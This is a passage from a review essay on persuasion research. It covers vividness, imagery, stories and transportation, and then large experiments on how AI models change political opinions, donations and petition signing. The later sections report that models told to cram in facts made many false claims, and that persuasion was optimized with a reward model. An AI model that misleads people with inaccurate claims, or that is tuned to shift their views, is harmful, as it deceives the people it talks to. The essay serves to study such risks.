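Other results count against memory as the main explanation. Blondé and Girandola describe an experiment by Shedler and Manis (1986) in which photographs made arguments easier to recall and changed people's judgements, but a statistical analysis suggested that the easier recall had not caused the change. In Blondé and Girandola's own analysis, by contrast, vividness had larger effects in experiments where people recalled more of the message. But only eight experiments on attitudes and four on intentions had the necessary data, and they differed in many other ways, such as topic.

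A second explanation is mental imagery. Picturing an event can make it seem more likely, even when a person learns nothing new about it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 US presidential election. Afterward, they thought the candidate they had imagined winning was more likely to win.

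Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found an effect on behaviour too, in *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (1982). They visited homes in Arizona when cable television was new there, told some residents about its benefits, and asked others to imagine enjoying those benefits. About 47% of those who imagined having cable later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the others. Since the two pitches described much the same benefits, the study comes close to a claim-matched comparison, with a real purchase as the outcome. But asking people to imagine themselves with cable gives them a task and makes the message about them, so a vivid description that people only read may have less effect.

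Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, told students about an invented illness. Students who imagined having symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it. Those who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. They may have taken the difficulty of picturing the illness as a sign that they were unlikely to catch it.

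*Making Warnings About Misleading Advertising and Product Recalls More Effective* (Trendel, Mazodier and Vohs, 2018) provides more direct evidence for imagery. It studied explicit attitudes, which people report when asked, and implicit attitudes, which are automatic reactions that researchers usually infer from quick sorting tasks. Warnings with and without images both changed explicit attitudes, but only those with images changed implicit ones. The implicit change disappeared when the researchers made it hard for people to form mental pictures, but not when they kept people's minds busy in other ways, so the mental pictures seem to have mattered more than the effort of thinking. An ordinary opinion questionnaire would have missed the difference in implicit attitudes, though psychologists disagree about how much such attitudes influence what people do.

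The evidence conflicts on whether vividness works better when people think carefully. In the experiment mentioned earlier, where vividness worked only when people were told to think the information through, the effect was very large (1.35 SDs), but there were just 30 participants. Smith and Shaffer found nearly the opposite. Fitting and ill-fitting images made a difference mainly to students who don't enjoy thinking. Across the experiments that Blondé and Girandola combined, the number of thoughts people wrote down did not predict the effect of vividness. The number of favourable thoughts did predict its effect on attitudes, but only six experiments reported that number.

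That result fits a theory that Jolita Kisielius and Brian Sternthal set out in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* (1984). They argue that the effect of a vivid message depends on how favourable the available information is. The flood scene might remind one household of the winter when their neighbours lost everything, and they would take the warning more seriously. A household reminded of the council's last false alarm would take it less seriously.

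Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, use the theory to explain why vividness so often seems to have no effect. The theory also helps explain another of Blondé and Girandola's results, that vividness improved attitudes more when the topic was positive, such as a product for sale, than when it was negative, such as a disease. But the theory can explain almost any result afterwards unless researchers find out in advance what a message will bring to mind.

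### Single victims, frightening warnings and appeals to feeling

Charities often tell donors about one child instead of describing a famine in numbers. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic gave people $5 and invited them to donate some of it. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. Psychologists call this the identifiable-victim effect.

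The effect looks much smaller across many studies. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 41 comparisons with almost 16,000 participants and found an average advantage of only about 0.1 SDs for an identifiable victim. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023), Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated parts of the Rokia study with about 1,000 people and found no effect. The donations were hypothetical, though, and people may feel differently about giving when they can keep the money. Even a reliable effect would be hard to attribute to vividness, because Rokia's story and the statistics give donors different information.

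Frightening messages do somewhat better. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.29 SDs, but some of the experiments compared a frightening message with no message. O'Keefe and Hoeken found an average difference of about 0.2 in a different set of 48 comparisons between stronger and weaker threats. The stronger version often describes a worse danger, so the two messages can differ in what they claim as well as in how frightening they are.

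Practical advice may add more than fear does. According to O'Keefe and Hoeken, messages that portrayed the recommended action as more effective had an average advantage of about 0.4 SDs over those that portrayed it as less effective. Messages that portrayed it as easier to do had a similar advantage. Without describing a vivid scene, a council could tell people that a high shelf will keep their papers dry and that moving them takes ten minutes.

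*The Influence of Affective and Cognitive Appeals on Persuasion Outcomes*, a meta-analysis by Ng, See and Cheung, compares emotional appeals with factual ones across 133 samples from 22 countries, with 29,338 participants. It leaves out stories and metaphors because these can affect both feelings and beliefs. Emotional appeals had an average advantage of just 0.1 SDs.

The advantage was about 0.2 in more collectivist countries, where people tend to see themselves as part of a group, and close to zero in more individualist ones. Ng and colleagues suggest that people in collectivist societies may more readily take on the emotions a message conveys. Countries differ in many other ways, so culture may not be the cause. Still, testing a chatbot only on Americans may not show how it will affect people elsewhere.

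### Why one average is a poor guide

O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalysed 30 meta-analyses, each about one choice that the writer of a message can make, covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants in total. The median of the 30 average effects was a correlation of about 0.10, or roughly 0.2 SDs. This is the difference between two versions of a message, so it doesn't mean that the messages themselves were weak. For example, two flood warnings could show no difference because both persuaded everyone on a street to leave the ground floor.

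The averages also don't show how much results vary. For each choice, O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new, similar study is likely to fall. A confidence interval is narrower because it shows only the uncertainty about the average. For vividness, they used Blondé and Girandola's attitude data, where the confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.4 SDs and the prediction interval from −0.34 to 0.98. A vivid message could therefore do much better than a plain one or noticeably worse. If the true effects follow a bell curve, as the calculation assumes, the plain message would do better in about one new comparison in six.

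The table gives the same figures for other choices, converted to standard deviations. The row on emotional appeals comes from Ng and colleagues, and the others from O'Keefe and Hoeken.

| Choice | Average advantage of the first | Likely range in a new study |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid or plain message | 0.30 | −0.34 to 0.98 |
| Identifiable or unidentified victim | 0.10 | −0.35 to 0.57 |
| Stronger or weaker threat | 0.20 | −0.86 to 1.32 |
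| Emotional or factual appeal | 0.11 | −0.66 to 0.87 |
| Stronger or weaker arguments | 0.39 | −0.17 to 0.97 |
| More or less evidence | 0.46 | 0.08 to 0.86 |

For 28 of the 30 choices, the prediction interval includes both positive and negative values. The two choices with a dependable benefit are a sales trick, in which the seller says something confusing and then immediately offers a reason to buy, and adding more evidence, which changes the argument's content. The advantage of more evidence over vividness rests on an indirect comparison, because the two averages come from different experiments with different topics and audiences.

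Researchers often respond to mixed results by looking for the conditions under which an effect appears, as Smith and Shaffer did with fit. O'Keefe and Hoeken checked how much this had helped by picking the condition with the largest effect for each of the 15 choices with enough data. That typically raised the correlation by only 0.06, and most of the prediction intervals still included both positive and negative effects. Untested conditions may help more, such as what a message reminds a particular reader of. For now, the vivid version has a reasonable chance of being more persuasive, but a writer can't count on it.

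There is therefore probably no single "vividness effect" that applies to every message. An evaluator can't assume that vivid wording adds the 0.31 from Blondé and Girandola to a chatbot's influence. A null result for one pair of messages wouldn't show that vividness is harmless either, since another pair might have a large effect. A persuader could even exploit this variation by writing hundreds of versions, testing them on real people and keeping the ones that seem to work, although some would have done well only by chance.

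An experiment to settle the question for a particular AI system would need to be much larger than most in this literature. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculate that a study needs 780 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10. The median study in their review had 161.

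## How does absorption in a story change beliefs?

A story holds a reader's attention for longer than a vivid phrase does, and psychologists have a separate theory of how stories persuade. In this theory, a person absorbed in a story raises fewer objections and comes away believing some of what the story implies. Many studies have found that absorbed readers agree more with a story, but there is much less evidence that absorption causes the agreement. Health stories, at least, have had only a small effect on average.

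### From the story to the belief

Green and Brock based the theory on Gerrig's comparison of a reader to a traveller. Readers absorbed in a story may not notice someone walking into the room. More importantly for persuasion, they may not think of facts that contradict the story. They can feel strong emotions about events they know are invented, and after an unhappy ending they may keep imagining how the story could have gone differently.

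Green and Brock suggest that absorption may change beliefs partly by reducing counterarguing, or thinking of objections. They draw on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who argued that people believe what they read by default and have to make an effort to disbelieve it. Someone caught up in a plot is unlikely to make that effort. A story can also feel like first-hand experience, which shapes attitudes strongly, and readers who grow fond of a character may adopt that character's views.

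Stories also give readers little to argue with. A story in which a child dies at a shopping mall can suggest that malls are dangerous without saying so, whereas an editorial states a claim that readers can dispute directly. Most people also read stories for enjoyment rather than to evaluate an argument.

Green and Brock set out a fuller version in 2002 and called it the transportation-imagery model because it gives mental images a central role. Van Laer and colleagues, who treat transportation as empathy plus imagery, extended the model to cover what leads to transportation and what follows from it. Transportation is more likely when the story has recognizable characters and a plot that readers can picture, and when the reader pays attention and knows something about the subject. Transported readers have stronger feelings and fewer critical thoughts, and their beliefs, attitudes and intentions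 move towards those expressed in the story.

A reader weighing an argument relates it to what she already knows, while a transported reader focuses all her thoughts on the story. She may be concentrating just as hard, but on what happens next. She also needs no personal stake in the subject to become absorbed, whereas people usually scrutinize an argument most closely when it affects them. Green and Brock point out that a reader can become absorbed in *Hamlet* without thinking that it has any bearing on current politics.

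The theory has since allowed that absorbed readers may keep some of the real world in mind. According to Green and Appel, attention rises and falls during a story and is most focused at moments of suspense. They describe a 2023 study by Tchernev and colleagues in which people who were more transported also thought more about themselves and the real world. A story can bring back memories that match it, and these seem to strengthen its message. Memories that contradict it may make readers critical and interrupt their absorption. This is close to Kisielius and Sternthal's idea that a vivid message works through whatever it brings to mind. Absorbed readers therefore seem better able to resist a story's message than the travel metaphor implies.

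### Green and Brock's experiments

Green and Brock tested the theory on students at Ohio State University. In their first three experiments, 440 students read "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page true story adapted from a bestselling book about how people die. In the story, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl called Katie to death while she is at the mall with an older sibling. A reader could easily conclude that malls are dangerous and that psychiatric patients need more supervision, though the story contains no argument for either.

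Afterwards, the students answered questions about these beliefs and filled in a questionnaire on how absorbed they had been. Green and Brock compared the more absorbed half with the less absorbed half. In each experiment, the more absorbed students thought stabbings were more common, by about 0.3 to 0.4 SDs. They also supported restrictions on psychiatric patients more strongly, by 0.1 to 0.4 SDs, though this difference was clear only when Green and Brock pooled the three experiments.

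Some students saw the story labelled as a newspaper report and others as a magazine short story. In the third experiment, another group read that it was a doctor's dream. The labels made almost no difference to how absorbed students were or what they believed afterwards. Telling people that a story is invented may therefore do little to protect them from its influence.

The second experiment, with 69 students, tested whether absorbed readers raise fewer objections to a story. Psychologists usually measure objections by asking people to list their thoughts about a message, then sorting the thoughts into those for and against it. This didn't work for the story, because students wrote things like "Horrifying", which is neither. So Green and Brock asked them to go back through the text and circle "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or made no sense. The more absorbed students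 circled about 4 on average, and the less absorbed about 10.

That fits the theory, but it doesn't show that absorption kept students from objecting. A student who found the story implausible from the first page would have been less absorbed and circled more false notes. The students circled them after finishing the story and giving their opinions, so the circles recorded what they could object to when asked, which may differ from what they objected to while reading. Green and Brock also had too few participants to test whether finding fewer false notes explained the difference in beliefs.

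### What the larger body of studies found

Van Laer and colleagues combined 132 results from 76 published and unpublished articles that had measured transportation. They report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. They adjusted these upwards to allow for imprecise questionnaires, so the correlations in the original studies were somewhat lower.

| Reader's response | Correlation with transportation |
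|---|---|
| Feelings that fit the story | 0.57 |
| Attitudes | 0.44 |
| Intentions | 0.31 |
| Beliefs | 0.26 |
| Thoughts about the plot and characters | 0.20 |
| Critical thoughts | −0.20 |

The largest correlations are the least informative. The usual transportation questionnaire includes the statement "The narrative affected me emotionally", so people who report strong feelings score higher on transportation almost by definition. Van Laer and colleagues also define an attitude as a person's evaluation of the story's plot, so part of the 0.44 correlation with attitudes may be only because people who were absorbed in a story liked it. Beliefs are a better test. Their correlation with transportation is 0.26, so differences in transportation are associated with about 7% of the variation in beliefs.

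The link between absorption and critical thoughts is weak, given how much it matters to the theory. Van Laer and colleagues suggest that people sometimes read a story for information, especially when it concerns their own lives, and may then examine it closely even while absorbed. They could not test whether fewer critical thoughts lead to changed beliefs, because too few studies had measured several responses together. They also had too little data on behaviour to include it.

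Readers were more transported by stories with plots they could easily imagine (0.29), lifelike stories (0.27) and stories with recognizable characters (0.20). But vivid images don't guarantee absorption. Green and Brock wrote a second version of their mall story, of the same length, that kept much of the imagery. In this version, a clown blowing bubbles gives Katie the giggles, and nobody dies. Among 38 students, transportation averaged 74 for the original and 62 for the second version, on a scale from 15 to 105. An AI system could therefore write vivid scenes that absorb hardly anyone because too little is at stake.

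People also differ in how much they rely on supplied images to become absorbed in a story. Isberner, Richter and colleagues (2018), in *Empowering Stories*, had 77 people either read or watch three Disney tales. Those who said they formed weak mental images were more absorbed by the films than by the texts, scoring about 5.3 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale. Those who said they formed strong images were about equally absorbed by both. A test that uses only text may therefore underestimate how much a video could absorb people who form weak mental images.

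*Storytelling in the digital era* (van Laer, Feiereisen and Visconti, 2019), a follow-up to the 2014 analysis, combined 138 results from 64 articles to examine when transportation correlates most strongly with persuasion. The correlation was stronger for commercial stories than for others (0.45 vs. 0.29), for stories by ordinary users than for those by professionals (0.40 vs. 0.29), and for people who took in the story alone than for those in company (0.37 vs. 0.27).

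They think that people may not expect a sales pitch inside a story, and that an audience makes people hide their emotions. Both explanations are plausible, but the studies also differed in many other ways. Advertising researchers, for instance, may ask about opinions that are easy to shift, such as liking for an unfamiliar brand. The figures also show only that absorbed and unabsorbed people differed more within studies of commercial stories, not that commercial stories persuade more people. People usually read a chatbot's stories alone, but a chatbot is neither an ordinary user nor a professional writer, so it's hard to say which of these figures would apply.

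### Does absorption cause the agreement?

All these correlations are weak evidence that absorption changes beliefs, because researchers usually measure transportation after the story and don't randomly assign people to be more or less absorbed. The absorbed readers may have agreed with the story before they began.

Some evidence suggests that people become more absorbed in stories that match their existing views or experience. Van Laer and colleagues describe a study in which people who had already consented to donate their organs were more absorbed in organ-donation storylines than others. In Melanie Green's *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* (2004), 152 students read about a gay man attending his college fraternity reunion. Those who knew someone gay, or knew about fraternity life, were more absorbed. If these readers also already hold more favourable views of gay people, absorption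 will correlate with those views even if the story changes nobody's mind.

Green and Brock checked for this problem by asking 50 students about their beliefs five to nine weeks before they read the mall story. The students' earlier beliefs did not predict how absorbed they became, but absorption did predict how far some of their beliefs changed. This is useful evidence, but a study of 50 people has only about a three in ten chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. People who are open to a story's message may also become absorbed more easily and be easier to persuade, whatever they believed beforehand.

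A stronger test would change how absorbed people are without changing the story, but this is hard to do. Green and Brock told some students to immerse themselves in the mall story as if they were actors preparing to play Katie's sibling, and told others simply to pay attention. In the third experiment, with 274 students, the two groups were equally absorbed. In the second experiment, Green and Brock had also tried to reduce absorption by asking a group to look for words too hard for a nine- or ten-year-old. Some of those students said they had tried but got too caught up in the story to do it.

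The word hunt lowered transportation in the fourth experiment, which used a less gripping story. A boy and his dog are stranded on ice and starving, but neither attacks the other, and a pilot rescues them. Students who hunted for hard words scored 59 on transportation, and those who read normally scored 64. Green and Brock also measured agreement with statements about loyalty, such as that a person should die for their best friend, on a seven-point scale. Students who read normally averaged 4.86, those who hunted for words averaged 4.65, and a control group that hadn't read the story averaged 4.50. So the word hunt removed more than half of the story's effect on agreement.

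It may have done so partly by making the story harder to follow. The word-hunters made slightly more mistakes about the plot, and when Green and Brock adjusted for this, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant, though it remained significant when they adjusted for a different measure of understanding.

The drop in agreement also seems too large for the drop in transportation to explain. The word hunt lowered transportation by about 0.4 SDs and agreement by about 0.3. Even if the correlation of 0.26 between transportation and beliefs were entirely causal, a fall of 0.4 SDs in transportation should lower agreement by only about 0.1 SDs. The extra drop could easily be due to chance, but the word hunt could also have weakened the story in other ways.

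Isberner and colleagues used a neater method in their second experiment. They showed 56 people a 23-minute film about a man without arms or legs who becomes a circus star. Beforehand, half read a review that praised the film's acting, suspense and emotional power, and the other half read one that criticized them. Those who read the positive review were more absorbed (6.0 against 5.4 on a seven-point scale). Their belief that they control their own lives also rose more, by 0.28 points against 0.06 on a six-point scale. But the reviews made no difference to a closely related belief, confidence in coping with difficulties, which rose by less than a tenth of a point in both groups.

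Isberner and colleagues estimated that roughly 30% of the reviews' effect on belief in control went through absorption, though the true share could be almost nothing or most of it. A good review might also work by putting people in a better mood or by making them take the film's message more seriously. Identification with the hero, which means sharing his goals and feelings, explained about as much of the effect as absorption did, and people who reported one usually reported the other. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment doesn't prove that absorption is the cause.

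They also list several less successful attempts, in which researchers either failed to change how absorbed people were or changed it without a matching change in persuasion. Absorption probably has some effect, since it would be odd if attention and feeling made no difference to what people took from a story. But 0.26 isn't a reliable estimate of that effect, because some of it may come from what readers believed or felt before they started reading.

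### Are stories more persuasive than other messages?

The theory explains why some readers might agree with a story more than others do. A story could still persuade less than a list of reasons, even if it best persuades the readers who are most absorbed in it.

The average effect of health stories looks modest. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) combined 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found a correlation of 0.063 between stories and persuasion, or about 0.13 SDs. Audio and video stories had a significant effect, but printed ones did not. Stories encouraging people to prevent or detect illness worked, while those urging them to give up a habit had no significant effect. The print result is relevant to chatbots because they mostly communicate in text, though a non-significant average doesn't show that every printed story fails.

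Other researchers are more confident that stories persuade. Adornetti (2023), in *Investigating conspiracy theories in the light of narrative persuasion*, calls narrative a powerful tool of persuasion and cites, among other work, a 2016 meta-analysis by Braddock and Dillard. She also cites Bullock, Shulman and Huskey (2021), who propose that stories persuade because they are easier to understand. If they are right, a story could persuade people without absorbing them, and an evaluator who found a story more persuasive than a report should check whether people simply understood the story better.

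Adornetti also discusses a case in which a story clearly failed to persuade. Nera and colleagues (2018) showed people an episode of *The X-Files* in which the heroes uncover a global conspiracy. Some answered questions about conspiracy theories before the episode and others after it. Watching the episode did not increase belief in conspiracies. In one of the two studies, people who answered before watching agreed slightly more with two of the theories.

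Adornetti objects that the two groups may have held different beliefs from the start, and recommends questioning everyone both before and after. Random assignment would resolve most of that concern, and participants who are questioned beforehand can guess what the researchers hope to find. A simpler explanation for the episode's failure to change beliefs may be that most viewers had long known what *The X-Files* is about and had already made up their minds.

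A newer meta-analysis, *Verbal persuasion in marketing* (Orazi, Hamby and colleagues, 2025), compares analytical processing, in which people assess a message's claims, with narrative processing, in which they enter into a story. It covers 229 correlations from 129 studies. Narrative processing correlated more strongly with outcomes such as feelings, attitudes and purchases, by about 0.3 on the correlation scale. The gap was much smaller for practical products than for products people buy for pleasure.

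This is weaker evidence for stories than it appears. Most of the original researchers measured how people processed a message instead of assigning them to process it a certain way, so the earlier objection applies here too. The comparison may also be biased against analytical processing. *Verbal Persuasion in Marketing* includes critical thoughts and counterarguing in that category. Someone who thinks of objections during an advert will probably like the product less, and this may lower the average for analytical processing as a whole. A person who weighs good reasons and accepts them could be as persuaded as someone absorbed in a story.

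Orazi and colleagues also wrote their own adverts, which show how hard it is to turn a list of facts into a story without changing the facts. The list version promotes running shoes with water-resistant uppers and five-star ratings from a running website and Amazon customers. In the story version, a runner splashes through a puddle in the same shoes, notices that their feet are still dry and gives the shoes five stars. The story keeps most of the selling points but replaces the approval of many customers with one runner's opinion. If readers preferred the list, they might be responding to its stronger evidence, and if they preferred the story, they would have done so despite its weaker evidence.

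### Do the effects fade or grow?

Most persuasion probably weakens as people forget the message, but stories may be an exception. Markus Appel and Tobias Richter reported in 2007 that fictional stories can have a "sleeper effect", in which people's attitudes move further towards the story after a delay and people become more certain of them. Van Laer and colleagues rely on this work when they describe transportation as having lasting effects.

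One possible explanation is that people remember what a story implied but forget that it was only a story. In Green and Brock's third experiment, about a third of participants gave the wrong answer when asked, within minutes of reading, whether the events were true. Across the experiments, the most common mistake was to think that fiction was fact. Green and Brock suggest that vivid images may cause this mistake, because memories of real events also tend to be rich in concrete detail. A reader who remembers the scene clearly might conclude that it happened. They admit, though, that some students may have thought they were being asked for their own opinion.

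Forgetting that a story is fiction can't fully explain its influence. In Green and Brock's fourth experiment, students had to confirm whether the story was fact or fiction before reading it. Only one of the 84 students in the fiction group then got it wrong, and fiction was still as persuasive as fact. Forgetting could still explain why a story's effect grows over time, if people at first hold back from believing it because they know it is invented.

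There is little evidence that a story's influence grows over time. Van Laer and colleagues call for more research on delayed effects. Green and Brock questioned people straight after the story, as did Isberner and colleagues. The mock jurors who read about spilled guacamole did lean further towards the vivid evidence two days later, but they had read a trial summary, not a story designed to absorb them. To find out whether a story's influence lasts, researchers would have to question people again after days or weeks and compare them with others who had received the same claims in plain form. Without that comparison, they couldn't tell whether the story's influence had lasted or people had simply remembered the facts in it.

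## When an AI system persuades, do facts or stories do the work?

When researchers tell AI systems how to argue about politics, facts change opinions more than stories do. Telling the systems to use stories works about as well as giving them no particular instruction. These results are the best evidence that vividness matters little to AI persuasion, and they come from much larger experiments than those on vivid wording. But nobody measured how vivid the stories or facts were, and facts no longer have an advantage when the aim is to get people to act.

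### Eight strategies compared

The main evidence is a 2025 study in which Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight persuasion strategies on 76,977 participants in the UK (42,357 different people, many of whom took part more than once). The study covered 707 political issues and used 19 language models, ranging from small open models to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Participants gave their opinion of a policy before and after talking with a model that argued for it, and the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

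For each conversation, the researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight prompts, or written instructions. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The table shows how many percentage points further each of the other prompts moved opinions than the basic prompt did, averaged over the whole study. The last column gives the average number of fact-checkable claims per conversation in the final experiment.

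| Strategy | What the prompt asked for | Difference from basic prompt | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | New facts, studies and expert opinion | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| "Mega" | Any mixture of the other strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Techniques from debates in the UK Parliament | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Signs that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic | No particular strategy | 0 | 4.3 |
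| Storytelling | Personal stories with emotional detail | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Appeals to the person's own moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Listening first and arguing later | −1.53 | 2.4 |

With the basic prompt, the models moved opinions 8.34 points further than the control group's. With the information prompt they moved them 10.60 points, or 27% more. The storytelling prompt also moved opinions by roughly eight points. Its average difference from the basic prompt was close to zero, with a margin of error of about half a point either way. The basic prompt let the models choose their own approach, which may have included some stories and vivid details. The comparison therefore shows the effect of adding more storytelling, not the effect of removing it altogether.

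The storytelling prompt's results also varied between rounds of conversations. In one round, all with the same version of GPT-4o, it did 0.75 points better than the basic prompt. In the final experiment, with four recent models, it did 0.80 points worse. Neither result is statistically significant alone, but the four rounds differ by slightly more than chance would usually produce. Storytelling may help only with some models or issues, much as vivid wording seems to help some messages and harm others. Even in its best round, though, the storytelling prompt gained less than a third as much as the information prompt did.

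### Counting the claims

To find out why the information prompt worked, Hackenburg and colleagues measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to count the claims, and it found 466,769 in more than 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

Prompts that led to more claims also tended to change opinions more. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight prompts it is very uncertain (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99). Each extra claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. The researchers estimate that information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across every combination of model, training method and prompt, and 75% among models that AI companies had themselves trained for conversation. Prompts that made participants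 feel they had learned a lot were also the ones that changed their minds.

This is good evidence that information matters, because the researchers assigned the prompts at random. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims made the difference, because a prompt changes many things at once. In the final experiment, the norms and debate prompts produced almost the same number of claims. Yet the debate prompt did 1.16 points better than the basic prompt, while the norms prompt did 0.91 points worse than the basic prompt despite producing nearly three times as many claims. Hearing that other people support a policy may be less convincing than hearing what the policy would do.

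The researchers' attempt to train more persuasive models raises a similar doubt. They trained a reward model on earlier conversations to predict which reply would persuade most, then used it to choose from at least 12 candidates at each turn. For two open models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. The rest could have come from better arguments, clearer explanations or more vivid wording, and the study can't separate these.

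Many of the claims were also false. The information prompt cut the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, accuracy fell because a model runs out of true claims when it has to make so many.

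### Against expert persuaders

In their 2026 comparison with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found further support for the idea that AI systems persuade by giving people a lot of information. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Besides beating elite debaters, the AI systems moved opinions 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did, and 5.6 points further than the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 ordinary people. The researchers had told the AI systems to use the information strategy, so these results compare fact-heavy AI systems with people, not with AI systems that tell stories.

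The AI systems had an advantage in speed. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. In a second experiment, the researchers made the AI systems write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. With these limits, the AI systems did 4.2 points worse and only tied with debaters who had received about eight hours of extra coaching.

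The limits also cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned were about 12 points lower for the slower systems, on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7 points. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the gap in persuasion between AI systems and people was small enough to be chance.

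However, the limits removed four-fifths of the words as well as two-thirds of the claims, and a 50-word reply has little room for a scene, an example or a telling detail. Claims predicted persuasion better than word count did, which suggests that length alone wasn't responsible. But vivid detail isn't the same as length, and the researchers didn't measure it.

The claim-counting explanation doesn't fit one comparison well. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they ended up making four or five. The slowed AI systems made about 12 but were no more persuasive. The debaters must have had some other advantage. Perhaps they chose better claims, or participants came to like them.

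Storytelling probably doesn't explain the debaters' success. In 71% of all the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those led by information. This comparison is the closest thing to a test of human storytelling in the study, but it is rough because it combines stories with two other approaches, it depends on persuaders' descriptions of what they did, and persuaders chose their own approach.

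The researchers also asked participants for their opinions again five to ten months later. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, a remainder that could be due to chance. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Some of the effect of information-heavy persuasion can therefore last, though most of it fades. These results don't show whether the effect of stories would have lasted longer, because the researchers did not report how the effects of different strategies faded.

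### Getting people to act

In the last of the 2026 experiments, AI systems and canvassers tried to raise money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by about 7p compared with a control group, while the AI system, Claude Opus 4.6, increased it by about 21p, more than three times as much.

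The researchers had told the AI system to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. Such facts can be emotional too, so the result doesn't clearly add to the evidence for facts over stories. Participants rated the AI system higher than the canvassers on all seven influences they were asked about, including how much the conversation had stirred their emotions. The largest difference was in how much it had helped them plan to act. People who had just decided to give may have rated everything about the conversation highly, so the ratings aren't enough to tell which influence worked. The canvassers were also typing to strangers, without the voice and facial expressions they would use in their usual work.

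Facts did less well in a direct comparison of strategies. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems ask people in the UK to sign real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on another website. The two experiments had 14,779 participants in total.

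In the first experiment, the information prompt raised support for the petitions by 0.20 SDs, while a random mixture of other prompts raised it by 0.07. But the information prompt raised signing by about 12 percentage points, and the mixture raised it by about 13. The second experiment compared eight strategies, and the same information prompt had the smallest effect on signing, raising it by 16.2 points. Combining all the other strategies had the largest effect (23.7 points), followed by helping people plan when and how to act (21.2) and building up from small commitments to larger ones (20.6). Stirring people's emotions raised signing by somewhere between 16.2 and 20.6 points.

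Changing opinions and prompting action may be different tasks. In these experiments, the AI systems changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among those who did. Someone who already agrees needs facts less and may only need a prompt to sign.

The researchers found no correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. They had only 15 conditions to compare in the first experiment and eight in the second, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. But the change in the information prompt's ranking is enough reason to doubt that facts work best for every outcome.

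This only modestly supports vividness. Emotion did better than facts at getting signatures, but by less than 4.4 points, and the planning strategy did better still. Stirring someone's emotions also doesn't require vivid wording, and storytelling wasn't one of the eight strategies.

### Emotional and rational messages

Some researchers have asked AI systems for emotional or rational messages instead of stories or facts. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites Simchon and colleagues (2024) and Bai and colleagues (2025) as evidence that emotional messages from AI systems persuade less than logical ones. That agrees with the 2025 study of eight strategies and fits the tiny average advantage that Ng and colleagues found for emotional appeals.

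In their own experiment, Marusich and colleagues varied how persuasively GPT-4o explained its predictions. They asked 320 people to make judgments such as whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The style did not significantly affect how often people were right. There was some evidence that people followed the AI system more often when they saw an explanation, whether or not the prediction was correct. The explanations were "narrative" only in the sense that they were written as prose, and the extremely persuasive ones used exaggerated and manipulative language, so the experiment is better evidence about salesmanship than about vividness.

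*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of delivering an argument. The researchers had GPT-4 try to change 3,681 Americans' opinions on immigration or on teachers' political views in the classroom. Some participants read a generic message and others read one tailored to them. A third group had a six-turn argument with GPT-4. A fourth had a "motivational interview", in which GPT-4 encouraged them to look to their own experience for reasons to change their minds.

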